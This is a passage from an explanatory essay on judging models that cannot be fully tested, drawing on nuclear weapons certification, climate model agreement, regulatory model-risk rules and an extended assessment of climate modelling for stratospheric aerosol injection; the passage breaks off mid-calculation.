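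A gate missing from the laboratories' list would be worse, and the committee found the list incomplete. It also warned that the codes leave out some physical processes, possibly including some whose importance nobody has recognised. The lithium-7 reaction in the Castle Bravo test was a process of this kind. The laboratories estimated U largely by rerunning a code with different inputs, which cannot reveal a process that the code leaves out.

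A part that is reliable in one system can fail in another, as happened with Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance unit had worked well on the older Ariane 4, and engineers reused it without testing it on Ariane 5's flight path. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so a number grew too large for the software to store. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

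The weapons codes also contain four adjustable parameters, which the committee called "knobs". Nobody fully understands the physics they represent, so designers set them to match old underground tests. A good match with those tests is therefore weak evidence that the codes are accurate. The committee added that even when a model's errors on past experiments are known, there is no clear way to estimate its error on an experiment that nobody has done. Experts have to judge how similar the new case is to the old ones. In its summary, the National Research Council accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to tested ones, but it asked them to find ways to measure "closeness".

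The nuclear case is therefore favourable, because the laboratories can compare their models with an archive of full tests. Researchers can test parts of an untried climate intervention, such as how particles form behind an aircraft, but they have no such archive to show that the parts work together as expected.

The committee also described two imaginary stockpiles, each of which looks 90 per cent reliable. In one, careless manufacturing has made a tenth of the warheads duds. In the other, all the warheads are identical, and there is a 10 per cent chance that scientists have misjudged a material and none will work. With two warheads, the chance that at least one works rises to 99 per cent in the first stockpile but stays at 90 per cent in the second.

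### When models agree

Using several models is similar. A second model helps only if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

The philosopher of science Lloyd (2010) argues in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* that agreement among climate models can be evidence. In her example, 14 models ran 58 simulations of the twentieth century in total, and all the models produced the warming of its last decades. The models treat clouds, oceans and many other things differently, but all include the effect of greenhouse gases on the Earth's energy balance. Building on work by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, Lloyd reasons that if sufficiently varied models share a causal core and all give the same result, that core probably produces the result and probably exists in the real world too.

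She also requires each model to fit observations, so she does not rely on agreement alone. One of her examples is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. The models matched observed changes in this height well, even though modellers had not used those changes to build them. The models also reproduce features of much colder and warmer periods, such as the last ice age 21,000 years ago. And scientists have supported some parts of the models directly, for example by measuring water vapour at instrumented sites.

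Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more independent. Suppose a result is as likely to be true as false, and any one model would produce it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. If one model produces the result, the odds that it is true are three to one. If five independent models produce it, the odds are 3^5, or 243 to one, but if the five are near-copies, the odds are still only about three to one.

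Real climate models are somewhere in between. Modelling centres borrow each other's code, and Reto Knutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that models with shared code simulate similar climates. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that a set of 24 models contained only about as much information as eight independent ones. Lloyd accepts that models may agree partly because their builders share conventions. Parker went further in a 2011 paper, arguing that agreement within a collection of models generally has no special weight, because modellers have not designed these collections to cover the plausible alternatives.

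Models can also agree and be wrong. Most climate models have been wrong about the tropical Pacific, and all ten South African HIV models were wrong about the share of adults living with the virus.

Lloyd's argument seems strong for global warming, because the models' shared core is supported by separate evidence, such as laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The argument is much weaker for a result such as a change in regional rain, which depends on formulas for small-scale processes that modelers may share out of habit. Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. The spread between models is therefore roughly a minimum for the uncertainty, and for stratospheric aerosol injection it is already wide on some questions, as the next section explains.

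### Experts who discount their own models

Experts can allow for errors that their models might share, as the IPCC did in 2013. In the scenario with the highest emissions, 90 per cent of the model results put warming by the end of the century between 2.6 and 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. The IPCC called that range only "likely", its term for a chance of at least 66 per cent, which is the source of the two-in-three figure that Thompson and Smith cite.

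That adjustment matters most for extreme outcomes, which are important in decisions such as how to design a sea wall. Suppose the models' results and the experts' beliefs both follow bell curves centred on 3.7°C. A range with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome must be made 1.7 times as wide to have a 90 per cent chance, so it becomes about 1.8 to 5.6°C. The chance of exceeding 5.6°C is about 1 in 400 if the models are taken at face value, and 1 in 20 after the discount.

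Thompson and Smith want every forecast to include the probability of a *Big Surprise*, which happens when something the model cannot simulate turns out to matter. No model can supply this probability, because the event cannot happen inside the model. A Big Surprise not only changes the forecast's probabilities but also shows that the assumptions behind them were wrong.

The IPCC's judgement implies a rough figure. Assume that the 90 per cent range is right unless there is a Big Surprise, and that a surprise always puts the outcome outside it. If s is the probability of a surprise, then

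0.9 × (1 − s) = 2/3,

so s is about 26 per cent. If some surprises leave the outcome inside the range, s has to be higher.

The weakness of expert discounting is that nobody has tested the discount either. People who worked on a model know its faults better than outsiders do, but they may be too attached to it. Experts in other fields have a mixed record. Later, better measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light fell outside physicists' stated margins of error much more often than those margins implied.

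A model that can't be fully tested can still be partly checked. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which organisers ask experts questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then give more weight to the experts whose probabilities were well calibrated. This screens out people who are badly overconfident, but someone can be well calibrated about next year's measurements and still be wrong about the end of the century. Thompson and Smith suggest asking what a modelling team would do with a hundred times its resources. If the team would build a better model instead of refining the current one's probabilities, it probably doesn't take those probabilities literally. Thompson and Smith also expect experts to find models of intermediate complexity easiest to judge.

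In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC relied less on the raw spread of model projections, partly because some of the newest models simulated warming that was too fast. It combined the projections with observed warming and separate evidence about the climate's sensitivity. This is better than choosing a discount by judgement, but it works only for quantities whose changes scientists have already observed.

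### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they mean that the chance is one in a billion if their argument is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

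Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster if it is. Then

P(disaster) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

For ordinary risks, the correction is negligible. If a surgeon puts the risk of a complication at one in ten, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the estimate is flawed changes the overall risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

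Ord and his co-authors divide the possible flaws into errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Checking the arithmetic finds only errors in the calculation. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat from the ground to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 400 million years old. The actual age is about 4.5 billion years. His model treated the inside of the planet as a solid that cools by conduction, but later physicists found that hot rock moves slowly and carries heat towards the surface.

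The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a more urgent version of the problem. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Only exploding a bomb could fully test this idea. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that this reaction would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

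In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller used pessimistic values for the reaction rates that nobody had measured. They found that heated air would still lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They nevertheless recommended more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation".

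Physicists at Los Alamos correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but eight years later the laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test. Given that record, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument seems far too low for the nuclear physics of the time.

A second, independent argument can help. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Physicists did something like this before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists first replied that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. But a black hole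 made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed this gap in 2008 by pointing out that very dense stars would stop even the fast black holes, and astronomers can see that such stars have survived.

Nobody can calculate one term in the formula, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the worked example, changing that risk from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the total from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate a risk, but it shows how little reassurance a single calculation can give when the stakes are very high. It also applies to doing nothing, so someone who doubts a model's estimate of the harm from an intervention should have similar doubts about its estimate of the harm from not intervening.

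### Rules for how much evidence is enough

Medical regulators deal with untested predictions more often than physicists do, and they have written rules for how much evidence a model needs. Several of these rules draw on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of medical devices. An applicant first states the question and the model's *context of use*, meaning its role in answering that question. The applicant then rates *model influence*, which is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together these give the *model risk*, and the evidence required rises with it. Because a wrong decision can do more harm in one use than in another, the same model can need very different amounts of evidence, which fits Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose.

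The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations in applications for medical devices. It later proposed a version for artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) works through two hypothetical cases:

| | Model influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Model risk |
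|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone decides which trial patients can go home after a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| AI checks how full drug vials are, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

The manufacturer in the second case has reduced the model risk without improving the model, because the staff's measurements provide separate evidence.

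ICH, an international body of drug regulators and companies, extended the approach to all kinds of modelling in drug development with its M15 guideline, adopted in January 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) records final adoption by the agency's medicines committee that month. The FDA issued the US version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June. Under the US version, a model's influence is generally high when it is the only support for a decision. The rating for the consequence of a wrong decision combines the severity and likelihood of harm.

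The FDA's guidance on AI has moved more slowly. Public comments closed in April 2025, but the guidance was still a draft more than a year later, according to Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and the agency's own page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. By mid-2026, Marty Makary, the commissioner who had promoted AI, and the chief AI officer had both left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but that the departures raised doubts about how fast the agency's plans would advance. Neither the draft nor M15 is legally binding, and companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

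The ratings of low, medium and high are judgements too. Applicants propose them, and a lower rating means less work for the applicant. M15 calls for a written justification of each rating, and the FDA encourages companies to agree on the ratings and tests with it early. M15 also recommends that modellers set out their tests and criteria before they see the data, much as Howerton and Lessler recommend for scenarios.

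Such rules work best when an applicant can collect more evidence. In some high-risk cases, M15 treats a comparison with independent data as essential. If a government applied the same rules to stratospheric aerosol injection, it would have to rate both the models' influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as high, and it would have no full-scale data to compare the models with. It could still lower the model risk by finding evidence that does not come from the models, as the vial manufacturer does, or by choosing a version of the action that would do less damage if the models were wrong.

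## How far can climate models be trusted on stratospheric aerosol injection?

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) imitates large volcanic eruptions, which cool the Earth for a year or two by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere. Climate models supply most of the evidence about how it would work. Scientists have observed some steps in the process much more closely than others, so the models are more trustworthy on some questions than on others.

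### From aircraft to a cooler planet

Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. According to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, cooling the planet by 1°C would take around 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, or just under 10 million tonnes a year. For comparison, London Heathrow has about 650 take-offs a day.

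Over about a month, the sulphur dioxide reacts with other chemicals in the air to form sulphuric acid. Models calculate this step from well-known chemistry, and researchers have checked the results against satellite images of volcanic plumes, such as that from the Raikoke volcano in the north-west Pacific in 2019.

The acid then condenses into tiny droplets, which grow as more acid settles on them and as they collide and merge. A model's grid cell is typically 100 km wide, so modellers approximate the droplets with simplified formulas. Droplet size matters because larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner. Injecting more sulphur makes larger droplets, so the last tonne cools the planet less than the first.

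Winds spread the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months, but few droplets cross into the other hemisphere unless aircraft release the gas near the equator. Models calculate winds from the equations of fluid motion, but they use a coarse grid and their stratospheric winds differ considerably. As a result, the same injection in the tropics produces quite different aerosol layers in different models.

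If modellers know the amount and size of the droplets, they can calculate fairly reliably how much sunlight the layer reflects. The droplets also absorb some heat, which warms the stratosphere and can change its winds. Most of them fall out within a year or so, and aircraft have to replace them.

Finally the ground and the ocean cool. How much they cool depends on clouds and other feedbacks, which models approximate, as they do for greenhouse warming. Very roughly,

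cooling = tonnes per year × years in the stratosphere × sunlight reflected per tonne × °C per unit of forcing.

Errors in the last three terms multiply. If one model's value for each term is 26 per cent higher than another's, its estimate of the cooling is about twice as large (1.26³ ≈ 2).

### The Pinatubo forecast

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. That is about as much as a programme aiming for 1°C of cooling would inject in one or two years. James Hansen's group at NASA used the eruption to test the climate model behind its 1988 projections.

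Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) published their forecast in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* before most of the cooling had happened. They assumed Pinatubo's droplets would block nearly twice as much sunlight as those from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. The table compares the forecast with what happened.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest global surface cooling | About 0.5°C | 0.3 to 0.5°C |
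| Coolest period | Late 1992 | Mid-1992 or late 1992, depending on the account |
| Summers in the middle of continents | Noticeably cool | Cool in 1992 and 1993, especially in the American Midwest |
| Return to record warmth | Later in the 1990s | New records by 1998 |

The range for the observed cooling after Pinatubo comes from the Royal Society. Parker, Wilson and colleagues, in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, put the peak at up to 0.5°C, in mid-1992. Discover (1994) reported the cool summers and placed the coolest point late in the year.

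This was an out-of-sample test, and it is probably the best evidence that climate models can predict the effect of reflective particles. But Hansen's team gave the model an estimate, based on early observations, of how much sunlight the layer would block. The forecast therefore tested whether the model could predict temperature from blocked sunlight, but not whether it could predict what kind of layer a given mass of sulphur would produce.

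The forecast was also less accurate in its details than in its main result. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), a review by Hansen's group, found that the model had somewhat overestimated the cooling of the surface and lower atmosphere. An input error may explain part of this. The team had assumed that Pinatubo's forcing was 1.7 times El Chichón's, but later estimates of how much light the two aerosol layers blocked imply a ratio nearer 1.5.

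The same review averaged the temperature record over five large eruptions since 1883, including Pinatubo. The average cooling peaked at about 0.25°C (± 0.1°C), whereas models typically produced about 0.5°C for eruptions of this size. Sato and colleagues thought the models might be underestimating how much heat the ocean supplies, or missing an effect of the particles on high clouds.

The forecast did worst on northern winters. Parker and colleagues found that changes in the winds made the continents warmer in the winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93 than the model had predicted. This looks like a structural error, because Hansen's model had only one or two layers in the stratosphere and could not properly simulate how a heated stratosphere affects the winds below. The Royal Society describes a more recent comparison of six models. In all six, particles near the equator strengthened the winter winds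 over the North Atlantic, bringing more rain to northern Europe and less to southern Europe. Hansen's model could get the global temperature about right without this process.

### Why one eruption is not decades of injection

Pinatubo released its sulphur all at once, mostly into clean air. An SAI programme would keep adding sulphur to a layer that already contained droplets, so much of the new acid would settle on old droplets and make them larger. The eruption therefore gives little direct evidence about how large the droplets would grow after ten years of injection.

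The particles from an eruption also disappear before the climate has fully responded. In model simulations of a lasting change in forcing, about half of the eventual temperature change happens within ten years and about two-thirds within a hundred, because the deep ocean responds slowly. An invented example shows why a short test reveals so little about the long run. Suppose each year's extra cooling, in °C, is

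(sunlight lost − k × cooling so far) ÷ 8,

where k measures how strongly the planet resists a change in temperature, and 8 stands for the heat stored in the upper ocean. On a sensitive planet k is 0.8, and on a less sensitive one it is 1.6. An eruption removes 3 units of sunlight in the first year, 1.5 in the second and none after that.

| | Sensitive planet | Less sensitive planet |
|---|---|---|
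| Largest cooling after the eruption | 0.53°C | 0.49°C |
| Eventual cooling if the planet loses 1 unit of sunlight every year | 1.25°C | 0.63°C |

Decades of injection would cool the first planet twice as much as the second, but their cooling after the eruption differs by only 0.04°C. Sato and colleagues estimate that natural variation makes the measured cooling after eruptions uncertain by 0.05 to 0.1°C, so nobody could use the eruption to tell the two planets apart. Sato and colleagues also note that in general, the short-term response to volcanic particles depends only weakly on how sensitive the climate is in the long run.

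Rainfall is even harder to infer from an eruption. Land cools faster than the sea, so for a year or two after an eruption the temperature contrast between them, which monsoons depend on, is unusual. Under decades of injection the sea would have time to cool as well, so rainfall might respond differently. The Royal Society adds that eruptions provide little or no information about how long-term SAI would affect recurring patterns such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

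### What the models agree on

Most of the evidence about long-term injection comes from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), in which modelling centres simulate the same hypothetical programme and compare the results. Fewer centres take part than in the standard comparisons of climate projections.

In every model that simulates a substantial programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the planet cools. The climate scientists Ben Kravitz and Douglas MacMartin concluded in a 2020 review that solar geoengineering, the general name for reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, would be "virtually certain" to lower the global average temperature. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, by the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni, cites that review approvingly. The conclusion seems right, and it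 has support beyond agreement among models that share code. Basic physics implies that a planet that absorbs less sunlight will cool, and people have observed this after several volcanic eruptions.

Models also agree that SAI would reduce global rainfall more than lowering greenhouse gas levels would for the same amount of cooling. Particles cut the sunlight that evaporates water from the surface, whereas greenhouse gases act mainly on heat leaving the planet. For example, using invented percentages, if greenhouse gases warmed the world by 1°C and raised global rainfall by 2 per cent, and SAI then removed the 1°C but lowered rainfall by 3 per cent, the world would return to its original temperature with about 1 per cent less rain. Rainfall over land and river flow both fell after Pinatubo, which supports the direction of this effect.

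Eruptions also support a third result, that particles confined to one hemisphere cool it and shift the tropical rain belt towards the other. Eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. In simulations, injecting similar amounts on both sides of the equator largely avoids the shift.

Kravitz and MacMartin also reported that, in models, solar geoengineering keeps the climate of nearly all regions closer to its historical state than unchecked warming does. That claim is weaker because it depends on the models' regional output, which has done much worse than their global output when tested against past climate.

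### Cooling per tonne

Models agree much less about how much sulphur a given amount of cooling would take. The Royal Society estimates that 1°C of cooling would require 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. In a comparison of five models, 20 million tonnes a year produced a forcing of −0.8 to −2 watts per square metre. By contrast, scientists know the forcing from carbon dioxide to within about 12 per cent.

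In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026), Dakota Gruener, who leads Reflective, a non-profit that supports research on SAI, also puts the disagreement at about a factor of two. Gruener attributes about 40 per cent of it to how droplets form and grow, and the rest to the other steps, such as the winds that carry the droplets and the response of the climate.

A government could cope with part of this factor-of-two difference by starting small and adjusting the amount (see the next section). The side effects are harder to adjust. If 1°C of cooling takes 16 million tonnes instead of 8, twice as much sulphur will fall back to the ground, and the stratosphere will probably heat up more. Two models can therefore predict different side effects even when the amount in each is adjusted to produce the same cooling.

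Marine cloud brightening, the other much-studied proposal, is harder to model. Ships would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean, giving the clouds more and smaller droplets so that they reflect more sunlight. Bright tracks in the clouds behind ships show that particles can do this. But cloud droplets form on scales far too small for climate models, and estimates of the salt needed for a given cooling vary about tenfold. After a large Icelandic eruption in 2014–15, models reproduced the smaller droplets reasonably well but generally missed an apparent increase in cloud cover. In some conditions, extra particles could darken clouds. The effects also depend heavily on location. In simulations that brightened clouds over the south-east Atlantic, the Amazon became warmer and drier.

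### Rain in a particular place

Climate models are weakest at predicting local rain, which matters more to farmers and water managers than the global average. Hirasawa (2026), a study posted in November, used four climate models to compare rainfall in six monsoon regions under three strategies, each of which held global temperature at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The strategies were injecting particles at middle latitudes, injecting them at high latitudes in certain seasons, and brightening clouds over mid-latitude oceans. The study looked at when the rains began and ended, how much fell, how often it rained and how hard.

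In the simulations without intervention, rainy-season rainfall increased in most regions as the world warmed, and both kinds of SAI reduced those increases. For most combinations of region and measure, however, the differences between models were larger than the differences between strategies, so the projection a government received would depend more on which model it consulted than on which strategy it was considering.

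Climate models can still help a government choose an injection strategy when their projections differ widely. Suppose one model projects 2, 3 and 4 per cent more rain under strategies A, B and C, while another projects 5, 4 and 3 per cent less. The models differ by 7 percentage points on every strategy, much more than the 2 points between A and C within each model, yet both project the most rain under C. A government could use them to choose between A and C, but not to learn whether its farmers would get more rain than they do now.

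South Asia was the exception, because for most measures there the choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of model. This suggests that someone planning an intervention would have to pay particular attention to the Indian monsoon. It is weaker evidence that the models simulate the monsoon correctly, since four models can agree because they share a fault, as the section on agreement explained. According to the Royal Society, climate models have long simulated an Asian summer monsoon that is often too weak and does not reach far enough north.

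Models also disagree about regional rainfall in a warming world without SAI, so a government would face this uncertainty whether or not it used SAI. The uncertainty is harder to judge with SAI, though, because researchers can check the models' response to greenhouse gases against decades of observations but have no comparable record for it.

Studying the effects of SAI on a single valley requires another layer of approximation. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026) released finer-grained projections for this purpose in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*. They used past local observations to translate the output of two climate models from cells about 100 km wide to cells about 25 km wide. The method extrapolates again, because it assumes that the past relation between large-scale and local weather would still hold under SAI. They applied two versions of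 it so that other researchers can see how much the translation itself changes the results.

### Ozone

Stratospheric ozone absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, and the droplets from SAI would affect this ozone in two ways. They provide surfaces on which chlorine and similar chemicals, left over from old refrigerants and other products, destroy ozone faster. They also heat the stratosphere, which changes its chemistry and winds.

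*FIRE and MUD*, the US Geological Survey's volume on the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, records that ozone at middle latitudes fell to its lowest measured level in 1992–93 and the Antarctic ozone hole grew to an unprecedented size in 1992. It is therefore reasonable to expect some ozone loss from SAI in the next few decades.

The size of the ozone loss is less certain. The Royal Society reports that SAI could delay the recovery of the ozone hole, but that the effect depends strongly on where, when and how much material aircraft release. Weaknesses in the models' chemistry also limit confidence. Damage from leftover ozone-depleting chemicals should shrink as they disappear from the atmosphere, so the ozone loss after the 1991 eruption may overstate what the same amount of sulphur would cause in 2070, though the sulphur would still heat the stratosphere.

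### If the injections stopped

Particles last about a year in the stratosphere, but about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after a thousand years. SAI would offset the warming from that carbon dioxide without removing the gas, so the warming would return if SAI stopped. Researchers call this termination shock.

The Royal Society expects the climate to return close to its state without SAI one to two decades after SAI stops, with at least half of the hidden warming appearing in the first ten years. If SAI were hiding 1°C when it stopped, and greenhouse gases were still adding 0.2°C per decade, the world would warm by at least 0.7°C in a decade, more than three times as fast as from greenhouse gases alone. Even 0.4°C of hidden warming would cause faster warming than in recent decades. Plants and animals that cannot move or adapt quickly would be at particular risk.

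In one GeoMIP experiment, four models simulated injecting 5 million tonnes a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopping. Temperatures in the models soon climbed back towards where they would have been without SAI. The models deserve a good deal of trust on this point because scientists have seen volcanic particles disappear within a few years and global temperature then recover, and the rest of the argument depends only on carbon dioxide staying in the air.

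If a programme injects a fixed amount of sulphur and the particles cool less than expected, less warming would return when injection stops. But if its managers keep adding sulphur until the planet reaches a chosen temperature, the twofold uncertainty about cooling per tonne affects how much sulphur they need, not how much warming would return.

A pause in injection of a few months, or up to a year, should not cause a large, sudden warming, so operators would have some time to resume after an accident or a political crisis. They might have to keep the programme going for many decades, or even centuries. Nobody could know at the start how long, because that would depend on future emissions, how much carbon dioxide people later removed from the air, and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

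### What could an outdoor experiment settle?

The models could be tested by cooling the planet slightly and measuring the result, but an experiment large enough to give a clear result might be hard to distinguish from using SAI. A study cited by the Royal Society estimated that a three-month experiment in the tropics would have to be three times larger than Pinatubo before satellites could confidently detect its effect on the Earth's energy balance.

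Detecting the effect of a real programme would take time as well. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of Beijing from one model, with identical emissions and identical injections beginning in 2035, that differ only in natural variability. Over the next ten years, Beijing warmed faster than before in the first, kept warming in the second, levelled off in the third and cooled in the fourth. Residents in the first simulation might well have concluded that SAI had failed, and those in the fourth that it had succeeded. A large volcanic eruption during the programme would make its effect even harder to detect.

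Researchers who want to work outdoors have proposed testing individual steps, and the releases have been very small. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a proposal to release about 1 kilogram of particles, far less than an ordinary flight emits. SRM360, a website that covers this research, reports that a small team launched two balloons in 2021 and 2022, one of which released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide. Harvard researchers planned a more elaborate balloon experiment, called SCoPEx, but cancelled it.

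Interest has since grown. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £57 million programme on cooling the climate, which includes small outdoor experiments. One of its projects would expose mineral dust to the stratosphere in a box beneath a balloon and bring it back without releasing any. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists the project as running from 2026 to 2028. Stardust Solutions, an American–Israeli start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* notes that it is unclear whether the company has carried any out, or will. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reports that Stardust published its own rules for the technology that month.

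O'Loughlin and Visioni defend some of these small experiments. Laboratories have difficulty reproducing stratospheric conditions, and volcanoes release far too much sulphur at once to show how a small plume of droplets grows. Good instruments could measure this growth in a small release, and modellers could use the results to improve their formulas. O'Loughlin and Visioni would judge each proposal by its scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. They accept that small experiments cannot resolve most large-scale uncertainties, including how monsoons would respond.

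The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to field trials in a 2025 letter to the *Guardian* about the ARIA programme. They wrote that nobody had made the case that trials could answer "any of the really important questions" about sustained global use, and feared that even small trials would help develop a technology that a reckless leader or billionaire might then use.

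Both sides accept that a small plume would reveal almost nothing directly about the monsoon. They disagree about whether what it could reveal is worth the risk. Pierrehumbert and Mann have a strong case. Small experiments would mainly clarify cooling per tonne, which a cautious government could partly learn by adjusting the dose. Regional rainfall matters more to most people, and the experiments would leave it nearly as uncertain as it is now. The best reply is that droplet size also affects ozone loss and the heating of the stratosphere, which in turn changes the winds. Better droplet measurements could therefore rule out some versions of SAI before anyone tried them. Whether that is worth making the technology easier to use is a political judgement that climate models can't settle.

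### Reflective's plan

In September 2026 Reflective published the most detailed plan so far for reducing these uncertainties. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* lists 45 research activities in phases, loosely modelled on clinical trials:

| Phase | Purpose | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory work and existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | – |
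| 1 | Small releases to see how droplets form and grow | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | Larger releases to see how winds spread them | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | About two-thirds by the end |
| 3 | Gradual, monitored cooling | Ongoing | Not estimated | – |

The low estimates for the first three phases total ten years and $370 million, which Gruener calls lower bounds and not a forecast. The high estimates total 22 years and nearly $1.4 billion. Phase 1 would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, roughly a millionth of what a programme aiming for 1°C of cooling would use each year. Before the larger releases, and again before any deliberate cooling, independent reviewers would check the evidence against criteria set in advance. If the results were poor, the researchers would repeat the work or stop.

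Suppose model estimates of the cooling from a fixed injection currently range from 0.7 to 1.4°C. Cutting the width of that range by a quarter, the smaller of the expected cuts, would leave about 0.8 to 1.3°C, and cutting it by two-thirds would leave about 0.9 to 1.2°C. Phase 1 would therefore leave a government with much the same practical problem as today, and most of the gain would come from the larger and more controversial releases.

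These figures are Reflective's own estimates, and nobody can check them until the experiments are done. Reflective has an interest in showing that the research would be worthwhile, although it also writes that the roadmap will have succeeded if it shows SAI to be a bad idea. The estimates cover only the uncertainty that researchers already know about. An experiment can also reveal a process that every model has left out, and the uncertainty range should then widen. That would be a useful result, but a funder who expected steady progress might see it as a failure.

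The last gate, before phase 3, is the hardest to design because even a flawless phase 2 would show only how the particles form and where they go. Until cooling began in phase 3, predictions of the climate's response over decades, including changes in the monsoons, would still come from models.

### Should anyone use it?

The Royal Society does not rule out SAI. It found robust evidence that a globally coordinated programme could lower global temperature and reduce some harms of climate change, such as extreme rainfall and rising seas. It also found that SAI could make regional changes worse, especially if one country acted alone or injected particles in only one hemisphere. It agrees with the IPCC that reflecting sunlight should be, at best, a supplement to cutting emissions, and calls for a thorough international assessment of all the issues, including ethics and public opinion.

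Others want to prohibit its use. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. They argue that its risks can never be fully known in advance, that the world has no fair way to control it, and that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, Chalmin (2026), writing for campaigners who oppose all geoengineering, warns that funding for high-altitude research is growing fast. According to Geoengineering News, the European Union called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deployment. Between 2024 and 2026, many US state legislatures considered bills to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

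Better models would address only part of this case. If they reliably showed that SAI would harm no region, the argument about unknown risks would be much weaker. The argument about control would remain, because a country that could cool the planet safely would still be setting the temperature for everyone else. Accurate models could worsen that dispute by showing each government which strategy would be best for its own rainfall. Supporters of research reply that refusing to study SAI would not stop a desperate government from using it, and would leave everyone else less able to predict the consequences.

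## How should a decision allow for a model that may be wrong?

A government that had to decide about SAI soon would be relying on models that may be wrong, whatever research goes ahead. Statisticians, economists and engineers have developed several ways to allow for this. Small invented examples are enough to show how these methods work and what they assume.

### Discounting the prediction

Suppose a model predicts that a new tutoring programme would raise test scores by 10 points. Programmes of this kind have had true effects that average about zero and typically lie 5 points above or below it. Statisticians call an expectation like this, which the analyst holds before seeing the prediction, a *prior*. The model's predicted effects for earlier programmes were typically off by 10 points. The analyst should then multiply the prediction by

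weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance) = 5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.2,

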